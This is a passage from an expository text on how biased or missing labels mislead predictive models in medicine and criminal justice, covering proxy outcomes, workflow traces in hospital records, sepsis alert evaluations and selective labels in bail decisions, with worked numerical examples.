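A proxy is harder to correct when the decision the model informs also changes the proxy. Patients in a care programme see nurses more often, which might prevent a heart attack but also adds to their bills and diagnoses. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical patient who would have an undiagnosed heart attack without the programme. With the programme, she would avoid the heart attack but be wrongly diagnosed with one. Her record would be wrong in both cases, but the direction of the error would depend on whether she was enrolled.

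A hospital deciding whom to enrol wants to know what would happen to each patient without the programme. Predicting the outcome under a particular decision, whether or not the patient received it, is *counterfactual prediction*. Let Y(d) be the true outcome and Ỹ(d) the recorded one under decision d, with d = 1 for enrolment and d = 0 for no enrolment. The formula for label noise then applies to each decision separately, with its own miss rate and false-positive rate:

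P(Ỹ(d) = 1 | X) = f_d + (1 − m_d − f_d) × P(Y(d) = 1 | X)

Guerdan and colleagues estimated these rates from the synthetic hospital data. They treated high spending as the recorded outcome and a high number of chronic conditions as the true one, with both cutoffs at the 55th percentile. Among unenrolled patients, f was 0.37 and m was 0.39. Among the 452 enrolled cases, f was 0.64 and m was 0.13. An enrolled patient with no real need would therefore have a 64% chance of high spending. Correcting that figure with the rates for unenrolled patients gives (0.64 − 0.37) / 0.24 = 1.125, which is impossible for a probability. Some of the difference between the two groups' rates may come from selection, since the hospital enrolled people whom the algorithm predicted would be expensive.

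To predict outcomes without the programme, the method trains only on unenrolled patients and makes two corrections. One deals with the wrong labels. Training normally penalises a prediction by an amount that depends on the label: call it L₁ if the label is 1 and L₀ if it is 0. The method replaces these penalties with

- for a recorded 1: [(1 − f)L₁ − mL₀] / (1 − m − f)
- for a recorded 0: [(1 − m)L₀ − fL₁] / (1 − m − f)

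An ill person is recorded as 1 with probability 1 − m and as 0 with probability m. Averaging the two new penalties with these weights gives exactly L₁, the penalty a correct label would have given. For healthy people, the corresponding average is L₀.

The other correction adjusts for past selection. Unenrolled patients who resemble the enrolled ones are scarce, so each gets more weight, in proportion to 1 / P(D = 0 | X). This makes the training group resemble all patients. The weighting works only if the recorded features include everything that affected both enrolment and the outcome, which is doubtful when doctors use information that they don't write down.

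The analyst also needs the two error rates and can calculate them from two outside facts. Suppose a reliable test finds that some patients are not in need, and 37% of them still have high spending. Then f is 0.37. If a separate survey finds that half of all patients are in need, and 49% of all patients have high spending, then 1 − m − f is (0.49 − 0.37) / 0.5 = 0.24, so m is 0.39.

In an experiment on 60,000 artificial cases, a model trained on the true outcomes under the right decision reached 77% accuracy. The corrected method reached 73% to 75% with the true error rates, but only 65% to 69% with estimated ones. A model with perfect labels but no correction for the effect of the decision reached 60% to 62%. A model that corrected for the decision but not the label errors ranged from 51% to 75%, and did best when m and f were equal. This fits the earlier result that uniform noise leaves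 the 50% threshold unchanged.

The correction can fail when the outside facts it relies on are wrong. Guerdan and colleagues also tested the method on data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon, to which they added artificial errors. It did badly when it assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, because the highest estimated risk was only about 85%. An analyst who never observes the true outcome could not discover this mistake from the data. The basic method also assumes that everyone who received the same decision has the same error rates. This assumption is unreasonable for the health-spending algorithm, where the errors differ by race, so the method would have to be combined with one that handles group-dependent errors.

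### Defences of proxies

UnitedHealth defended its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. The study supports this, and such a model may be all an insurer needs to set next year's budget, but choosing patients for extra care is a different task. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. These programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even an insurer interested only in savings would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs. The top group selected by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, against 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and had a higher share of Black patients.

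The company also described the score as "just one of many data elements", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Doctors could in principle have corrected the score with what they knew about their patients, but at the hospital in the study they corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

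A more serious defence is that nobody can observe true health need. Obermeyer and colleagues agree that health has no single precise measure, but an analyst can often work out which way a measure errs. Milliman, a consulting firm that examined its own risk models for racial bias, notes that people on low incomes may be unable to get care, so some of their conditions never appear in insurance claims. If this happens more often to Black patients, the true gap at equal scores is larger than the measured one of 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The count of conditions is then good evidence against using spending to measure need, even though the count is inaccurate.

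The number of recorded conditions may still be a poor replacement for spending. If doctors in the worked example record every condition in group A but only four out of five in group B, a B patient with five conditions has four on file and ranks the same as an A patient who really has four. Changing the label from spending to recorded conditions would then leave the unfairness unchanged. The two proxies would also agree perfectly, which an analyst could mistake for evidence that both are valid.

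Mhasawade and colleagues worked out when a comparison between proxies is informative. They considered proxies that are consequences of the target, as a high blood sugar reading is of diabetes. Such a proxy is unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true state. If an unbiased proxy differs between groups at equal scores, the true state must differ too. Without further assumptions, a difference in the true state doesn't imply a difference in the proxy, because noise can hide it. In their simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap.

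This answers the objection that every replacement is also a proxy, but only when at least one of the proxies is unbiased. Analysts cannot tell which one that is from the numbers alone, so they need to know how each was produced. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether analysts can detect a biased proxy without an unbiased one to compare it with. Bills, diagnosis codes and most laboratory results depend on a visit to a doctor. An insurer could therefore learn more by offering a health survey and a blood test to a random sample of its members, including those with no claims, although some would decline.

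## Traces of staff routines in the input data

Even when the label is accurate and well chosen, a model can pick up institutional habits from its features. The stroke model gave weight to colonoscopies because its features showed who uses health care. Hospital records also show what staff suspected. Besides the result of a blood test, they show that somebody ordered it, the hour of the order and the time since the previous one. Doctors seldom order a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, for a patient who seems well, so the order itself suggests that the patient seemed ill, even before the laboratory has received the sample. *Workflow traces* are patterns like this that staff routines leave in the data.

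Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients in a hospital have sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 36 of the 50 and for 95 of the other 950. Then 27% of the patients with an order have sepsis (36 of 131), against 1.6% of those without one (14 of 869). If D = 1 means that a doctor ordered the culture, the order multiplies the odds of illness by

P(D = 1 | Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | Y = 0) = 0.72 / 0.10 = 7.2

The extra information comes from Z, what the doctor noticed but didn't write down, because D depends on it.

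A missing value can be evidence too, which researchers call *informative missingness*. Its meaning depends on where the patient is treated. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* (Albers, Elhadad and colleagues, 2018) uses blood sugar readings from two groups of patients in New York. Staff measured comatose, tube-fed patients in intensive care four to six times a day, largely regardless of how they were doing. Outpatients mostly had readings when they fell ill or came in for screening or a check on a chronic disease. A burst of readings therefore reveals much more about an outpatient's health than about that of a patient in intensive care.

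### What the hour of a blood test predicts

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information such traces hold. Their data covered 272 types of laboratory test and all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–06. Their models predicted whether the hospitals' records showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended. For each type of test, they compared the predictive value of the result, including any "high" or "low" flag, with that of the timing, meaning the hour, day of the week and interval since the last test of the same type. Every model also included age, sex and race.

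For 233 of the 272 tests, merely having the test on file had a statistically significant association with survival. The odds of death were higher for patients with any of 211 of these tests on file, and the odds for blood gas tests were among the highest. The odds were lower for the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

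The white blood cell count, which can rise during an infection, shows how timing can outweigh a result. The table gives three-year survival.

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

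Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a normal blood count taken at 4 am usually comes from a patient whose condition worried a doctor. Many of these patients were already staying in the hospital, but accounting for that explained only part of the pattern. Biology may explain some of the rest, because certain laboratory values rise and fall over the day. The hour of the test does not itself harm patients, so delaying the test until the afternoon would not save them.

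For 210 of the tests, Agniel and colleagues could also use a pair of consecutive tests. Either the results or the timing improved the prediction for 174 of these, and timing did better than results for 118 of the 174. Much of this advantage came from the interval between the two tests, which was the best single predictor more often than any other variable. With only one test per patient, the numerical result was the best single predictor for 106 tests and the hour for 104.

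These were deliberately simple models, without diagnoses, medications or smoking. A model that had those might gain less from the clock.

### Warning doctors about what they already suspect

A model that relies on these traces can seem to give early warning of a condition that staff already suspect. Suppose a nurse notices that a patient has a fever and is confused. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and the orders go into the record. The model has learned from past patients that such orders often come before a sepsis label, so its score rises and it sends an alert to the doctor who placed them. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation then counts the alert as a correct prediction made an hour in advance.

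In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, the warning system that did badly in the external validation described earlier. The model's features include antibiotics. The test used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team therefore evaluated the model three times, each with a different cutoff for which predictions counted. The pairwise score is how often the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without (0.5 for guessing).

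| Predictions included | Pairwise score | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any of the four | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as a patient picked at random would have had sepsis.

Only part of the drop shows that the model was copying doctors, because predictions made earlier in a stay also have less data behind them. To check this, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no features from doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's drop, from 0.62 to 0.47, was 0.06 larger, and this difference is the better estimate of how much it relied on the orders. The scoring method also put both models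 at a disadvantage because it used the highest score in each stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed 86 hours, while those with sepsis typically met the criteria after five, so patients without sepsis had many more chances of a high score.

Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". Epic's spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations with different workflows had published on the model's positive effect on patients. Such an effect is possible even if the model adds little information, since an alert might prompt a doctor who already suspects sepsis to act sooner. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis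 Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of only one study of the model that suggests better outcomes. That study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may also record milder cases.

The second version of the model, which hospitals can train on their own records, does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. So a model can be useful before doctors act, and the first version's failure wasn't inevitable.

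Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at nine hospitals in one health care system in the north-eastern United States without showing its scores to staff. Under the definition of sepsis it had trained on, its performance fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, but did not fall when they counted only those made before the first culture or antibiotic order. The team nonetheless reports no significant degradation, and a second measure, which reflects how many high-scoring patients really have sepsis, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both changes could occur if the lactate restriction left a sicker group of patients, in which sepsis is more common but harder to pick out.

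Both evaluations use the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts an infection as suspected only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Even a model that used only heart rate and blood pressure would therefore be predicting, in part, what staff will do. The time of onset is also doubtful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. An alert three hours before that onset would, on average, have come four hours after these clinicians wanted to start treatment.

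### Devices and scanners in medical images

Medical images contain workflow traces too. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those patients already have a drain. Nine of the other 900 patients have a drain for another reason. A model that detects only drains would find 80% of the collapsed lungs, and 90% of its alerts would be correct. Its pairwise score would be about 0.90. But it would miss all 20 collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, the only patients who still need the diagnosis.

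A model can also infer a diagnosis from the type of scanner. Staff often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the images from these machines look slightly different. A network can learn to treat that difference as a sign of serious illness. The networks that appeared to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays may have used this kind of shortcut. Testing a model on images without a treatment device, and separately on images from each type of machine, would expose both problems.

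### When the routine changes

The relationship between a trace and the outcome can also change after training. Suppose the hospital with 50 sepsis patients adds the blood culture to a standard set of tests for anyone with a fever. Staff now order it for 45 of the 50 patients with sepsis and for 380 of the other 950. Only 10.6% of patients with an order have sepsis, but the old model still gives each of them a 27% risk. If it sends an alert for any risk above 20%, alerts rise from 131 to 425, and nine more patients with sepsis get one.

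Staff shortages would cause the opposite error, again without any change in how ill the patients are. If overworked doctors order cultures for only 20 of the 50, the model gives the other 30 a risk of 1.6%.

Staff can easily make such changes without thinking of the model. In the Michigan data, 38% of the lactate orders came from an order set, a group of orders that a doctor can place together in the software, so editing the set could change a feature for thousands of patients. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. The second Epic model also depends on routine, because its scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can produce one. Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases for this reason, depending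 on the health system. The score at which the model caught 60% of the remaining cases ranged from 14 to 37, so an alert threshold copied from one hospital could be badly wrong at another.

In a public competition in 2019, teams built sepsis models for three hospital systems without seeing data from the third, and their scores dropped substantially there. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) reported in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* that scores dropped more for models with elaborate features for missing data than for those with simple ones or none. The entries also differed in other ways, so these features may not have caused the larger drop.

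### The case for using the traces

Agniel and colleagues argue against treating workflow traces as noise, because deleting them discards expert knowledge. For example, an order placed at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which appears nowhere else in the record.

In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) built a warning score, CONCERN, that uses when and how often nurses record things instead of the values they record. Its features include vital signs taken at unusual hours, comments attached to a reading, withheld medication and the content of nursing notes. Comments on oxygen levels were a strong signal. Nurses explained that they often write one when they have to keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading steady, so the reading looks normal while the patient gets worse.

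The team compared CONCERN with two common scores based on vital signs, MEWS and NEWS. The outcome was the first of death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. With all three scores in one model, a high CONCERN score was associated with a 6.69-fold increase in the rate of these events, compared with 1.74-fold for MEWS and 1.59-fold for NEWS. A high CONCERN score was about as informative 48 hours before an event as a high MEWS or NEWS score was six hours before. Part of CONCERN's advantage may be circular, because a worried nurse can call the rapid response team, and the call then counts as a successful prediction.

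Singh and colleagues tested the simplest kind of trace, whether staff had taken a measurement in a given hour. They gave a neural network measurements from intensive care, with or without an extra column for each measurement that recorded this. The table gives pairwise scores.

| Task | Without the extra columns | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Stay of more than three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
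| Sepsis at any time, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis soon, predicted every hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |

Both sepsis tests used a hospital system that was not in the training data, so the gain in the third row shows that traces can sometimes transfer. But the whole record includes tests that doctors ordered after they had diagnosed sepsis. Once the network had to predict hour by hour, the gain disappeared. The columns led to earlier detection of some cases, but also to more false alarms. (The small loss in the last row is within the margin of error.)

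### Which uses are safe

How useful a prediction based on traces of staff routines is depends largely on whether the person who receives it already knows what the trace reveals. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture learns nothing from a score that rose because of the order. CONCERN, whose score reflects nurses' worry, might tell a doctor a great deal if the doctor hasn't read the nurse's comments, and Rossetti and colleagues note that other staff rarely look at this documentation. The 2021 evaluation measured only prediction, however, so a trial is still needed to test whether the score helps patients.

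Planning is a fairly safe use. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free on Thursday doesn't have to find out before the doctors do, and the extra columns helped most in predicting length of stay. Research on past records is also fairly safe. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers who have insurance claims without test results could use short intervals between repeat tests to guess which results were abnormal. Both uses need rechecking whenever test-ordering habits change.

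Traces of staff routines are unsafe to use when deciding who gets a test or extra care. A patient whose symptoms nobody took seriously has few orders on file, and the model would treat this as a sign of health. (Tests that were never ordered also leave gaps in the labels, which is a separate problem.) An insurer could still use test frequency to forecast its costs, as Agniel and colleagues propose.

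Early warning is the hardest case. Removing every order from the features would discard some real knowledge, but keeping them risks the failure that Kamran and colleagues found. A hospital can train one model with orders and one without, then compare them only on predictions made before staff first acted. If the model with orders is no better there, the orders add nothing to the warning, and the model may break when someone edits an order set.

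## Outcomes hidden or changed by earlier decisions

A test that nobody ordered leaves a gap in the labels as well as in the features. Similar gaps occur wherever a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until his trial, the court never finds out whether he would have returned for trial if released. A bank never learns how the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an employer never sees rejected applicants at work. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*.

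Let D = 1 denote the decision that reveals the outcome Y, such as releasing a defendant or testing a patient. A model trained on the known outcomes estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among selected people with features X. A court or hospital usually needs P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among everyone with those features.

### When the gaps matter

Statisticians sort missing values by what causes them:

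- *Missing completely at random*: the gaps have nothing to do with the person. A hospital that tests every fifth patient by lottery would produce gaps like this.
- *Missing at random*: the gaps depend only on recorded features. If doctors test older patients more often and go by nothing except age, tested 70-year-olds are just like untested ones.
- *Missing not at random*: the gaps depend on something that is absent from the data and related to the outcome, such as a patient's grey, sweaty face.

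If outcomes are missing completely at random, the risk among the selected equals the risk among all. If they are missing at random, the two risks are equal among people with the same records, provided that some people with each set of records are selected. This equality fails when outcomes are missing not at random. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have identical records, but the doctor can see that 200 look ill. Suppose also that the test for a blocked heart artery makes no mistakes.

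| | Look ill | Look well | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Have a blockage | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Get the test | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Get the test and have a blockage | 48 | 4 | 52 |

A model trained on the tested patients estimates a risk of 21.7% (52 of 240). The true risk is 10% across all 1,000 patients and 6.3% among the untested (48 of 760). The model's estimate is too high because the doctors were good at choosing higher-risk patients to test, using information they didn't record.

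The records can't reveal the error either. They show 52 blockages and 760 patients without a result, so the true rate could be anything from 5.2% to 81.2%.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to compare a model with human decision-makers without guessing the missing outcomes. The method, *contraction*, works where similar cases go to many decision-makers, some more lenient than others.

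Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 830 and the strict judge releases 760. An analyst takes the 830, whose outcomes are all known, ranks them by the model's risk score, and removes the 70 with the highest scores as if the model had jailed them. That leaves 760 people, as many as the strict judge released. If 95 of them missed their court date, compared with 110 of the 760 the strict judge released, the model chose the additional 70 people to jail better than the strict judge did.

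In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made this comparison with data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%, whereas detaining the same number of people by the model's score would have cut them by 20.1%. The stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but drew only a third from that group.

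This depends on judges getting comparable cases. Kleinberg and colleagues found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics within the same courthouse, period and day of the week, although defendants weren't formally assigned by lottery. The lenient judges must also be no better than the others at spotting dangers not recorded in the file. If they were, the people they released would be unusually safe, and the model would get credit for the judges' skill.

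Ranking judges from strict to lenient can also hide differences in what they care about. *Multi margin selection in leniency designs*, an undated working paper, points out that two judges with the same release rate may jail systematically different kinds of people. In New York, the stricter judges released fewer people than the most lenient judges at every level of predicted risk. This suggests that the judges weigh recorded features similarly, but they may still disagree about unrecorded ones.

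Contraction can only test a model that is stricter than the most lenient judges. It cannot test the effect of releasing the 17.1% of defendants whom even those judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' larger estimates are that a model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% at the same release rate, or the number of people jailed by about 42% without more missed dates. These estimates have weaker support because the team had to fill in outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar released ones, which assumes that the outcomes are missing at random. The team reports qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about hidden information.

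Differences between judges can also help estimate the risk among all defendants. We could measure that risk directly if a judge released everybody. No such judge exists, but suppose 12% of released defendants miss court under judges who release 70%, 14% under judges who release 80%, and 16% under judges who release 90%. Extending the line to 100% gives 18%, although a curve through the same points could give a different estimate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate average risk by race. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* found that correcting for the hidden outcomes also made predictions more accurate.

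### What a trial can and cannot settle

If a model would release people whom judges jailed, the records can give only a range for how many of the people it released would miss court. Suppose it would release 750 of 1,000 defendants. Judges released 650 of those 750, and 90 missed court. The other 100 stayed in jail, so anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court. That puts the model's total between 90 and 190, or 12% to 25% of the 750. If 16% of all the defendants the judges released missed court, the model's rate could be lower or higher than theirs.

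A randomised trial can settle a related question, whether judges decide better with a model's advice. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this even though the outcomes of jailed defendants stay hidden. Suppose each arm of the trial has 1,000 defendants:

- Without advice, judges release 700 people, and 110 of them miss court.
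- With advice, judges release 720 people, and 108 of them miss court.

In each arm, an unknown number of people, N, would miss court if released. Random assignment makes N about the same in both arms. Without advice, the judges jail 300 people, including N − 110 who would have missed court, so the other 300 − (N − 110) = 410 − N would have returned to court. With advice, they jail 280 people, of whom 280 − (N − 108) = 388 − N would have returned. The difference is (410 − N) − (388 − N) = 22, so the advice spared 22 people an unnecessary stay in jail.

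The subtraction doesn't work for a model that decides alone, because nobody has carried out its decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues can only put bounds on its performance. Using both arms of the trial gives narrower bounds than Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach, which would compare the model with the more lenient arm.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Hospital records often show an untested patient as healthy instead of leaving the outcome blank, which can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose the 1,000 patients from the earlier example are group A, and a second group, B, is equally healthy. In group B, doctors test only 80 of the 200 patients who look ill and nobody who looks well.

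| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 10% | 10% |
| Patients who get the test | 240 | 80 |
| Blockages found | 52 | 24 |
| Risk learned from tested patients only | 21.7% | 30% |
| Risk learned if untested patients count as healthy | 5.2% | 2.4% |

A model trained only on tested patients would send more group B patients for testing, and a model trained on the filled-in labels would send fewer. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call the first outcome *bias reversal*. The more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group. For instance, if a judge releases Black defendants only when they seem exceptionally safe, released Black defendants will rarely miss court in the records. Whether a model inherits or reverses a bias therefore depends on how the decision affected the data and on the choice of label.

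Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the version with filled-in labels, which they call *disparate censorship*. The recorded label is Ỹ = Y × D, so it is 1 only if the patient is ill and gets the test. Suppose that illness depends only on the recorded features, and testing only on those features and the patient's group. Then

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, group) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(D = 1 | X, group)

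This is the earlier stroke formula when testing is the only step at which cases are missed. If doctors also use information they don't record, the second factor must be the testing rate among ill patients, which in the table is 52% for group A and 24% for group B.

Under Chang and Wiens's assumptions, outcomes are missing at random, so training on tested patients alone could in principle give the right answer. In practice it throws away most of the data, and if doctors follow a sharp rule about whom to test, some kinds of patient will hardly appear at all. Their correction uses everyone:

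1. Train one model to predict illness from the tested patients, and another to predict each patient's chance of getting a test.
2. Give every untested patient the predicted probability of illness as a provisional label. Tested patients keep their real results.
3. Retrain the illness model on these labels, with an extra penalty if the predicted risk times the chance of a test doesn't fit the recorded label.
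4. Repeat the last two steps until the predictions stop changing.

The penalty lowers predictions most for untested patients of the kind that doctors usually test. For an untested patient with a provisional label of 0.30, for example, the best-fitting prediction after one round would be about 0.24 if the chance of a test was 90%, but 0.29 if it was 10%. This moves undertested patients up in the ranking, which offsets the original bias. The real results of tested patients keep the predictions anchored.

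In one simulation, doctors tested a quarter of the population and were twice as likely to test the group with half the illness rate. A model that treated untested patients as healthy had a typical pairwise score of 0.657 against true illness. The corrected model scored 0.787, and a model trained only on tested patients scored 0.815. But across different versions of the simulation, the tested-only model's score fell as low as 0.623, while the corrected model's never fell below 0.768. Among models with scores of about 0.85, the corrected ones also had a smaller average gap between the groups' accuracy curves (0.028 compared with 0.050).

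Chang and Wiens then used records of 5,301 hospital patients, about 90% of whom had received a blood culture. They treated the recorded sepsis diagnoses as the truth and hid some of them by simulating various testing policies. The corrected model typically scored 0.620, against 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model that had all the labels. Three other methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than the corrected model, though one of them did worse than guessing overall. None of these scores is high, and the recorded diagnoses depended partly on which tests staff had ordered.

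No method reduced bias well when testing was very rare, and when testing was common, training on tested patients was enough. The correction can't learn anything about patients who have no chance of being tested. It also doesn't account for unrecorded signs such as the grey, sweaty face, because it assumes that the recorded features contain everything relevant to illness.

### Adding facts from outside the records

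An analyst needs outside information to account for what doctors saw but didn't record. In the example of 1,000 patients, a reliable survey showing that 10% of such patients have a blockage would be enough to work out the risk among the untested. There must be 100 blockages in total, and the tests found 52, so 48 of the 760 untested patients have one, although the survey wouldn't identify them.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, build this kind of knowledge into a statistical model. Each patient's risk is a weighted sum of recorded features plus an unrecorded part. The chance of being tested rises with that risk and may also depend directly on some features, which lets the model account for discrimination or screening rules. Many combinations of weights can fit the same records, so the model adds two constraints.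 One fixes how common the disease is in the whole population. The other assumes that certain features affect testing only through risk. For example, height might affect a woman's risk of cancer, but two women at equal risk should be equally likely to be tested whatever their heights.

Balachandar and colleagues tried the model on 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health research database. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, based on published statistics, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among women without a mammogram.

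Without the 2% constraint, the model's estimate of breast cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical research. Routine screening in Britain starts at 50, so younger women who get a mammogram tend to have a particular reason for one. Adding the constraint removed the false decline.

Nobody can check such a model directly against the missing results, but some of the untested women returned for a later visit. Among them, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed with cancer in the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The pairwise score was 0.63, similar to that of established models with comparable features. Women with a high estimated Z were about twice as likely to have a family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the features.

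But both constraints can be wrong. Published cancer rates come largely from diagnosed cases, so they may miss some of the same cancers as the hospital records. If tall women got more mammograms than short women at equal risk, researchers could not detect the mistake from the records alone.

### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Sometimes a missing outcome has consequences that can still be observed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used such consequences to study heart attack testing across 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or a catheterisation, a procedure that looks for blockages inside the arteries, after 2.9% of visits. The researchers trained a model on the tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, such as a stent to open the artery.

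Over-testing was fairly easy to establish, because tested patients have results. The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which looks reasonable, but about $1.35 million among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk. Overall, 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they might have had good reasons for not testing the rest. If the model's predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more positive tests, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same set of records. When the researchers added electrocardiogram traces, which had been available to doctors but not to the main model, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients with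 a trace, so the main model had clearly overestimated their risk.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart attack among untested patients over the next 30 days. The rate was 1.1% across all untested patients, below the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. It was 8.3% in the two highest-risk groups. Except for deaths, the count included only events in patients who returned to the same hospital system, so the true rate may have been higher.

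The researchers repeated the analysis for high-risk patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, and 4.3% of them still had a serious event. An electrocardiogram is cheap, harmless and useful for choosing medication, so doctors who knew the danger should have ordered one even if they thought the patient too frail for treatment.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing shifts, much as the bail study compares judges. Some emergency teams order more tests than others, and patients don't choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who came during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who came during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. There was no significant difference for patients as a whole. The comparison assumes that teams that test more don't also give better care in other ways.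 If they did, lower-risk patients would probably benefit too.

It is unclear how many untested patients should have been tested. Depending on the assumptions, estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number currently tested. The study also doesn't show what would happen to patients whom no shift tests.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A model can also go wrong when every outcome is known. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients with pneumonia.

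Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 5% | 2.5% |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded death rate | 6.5% | 9.25% |

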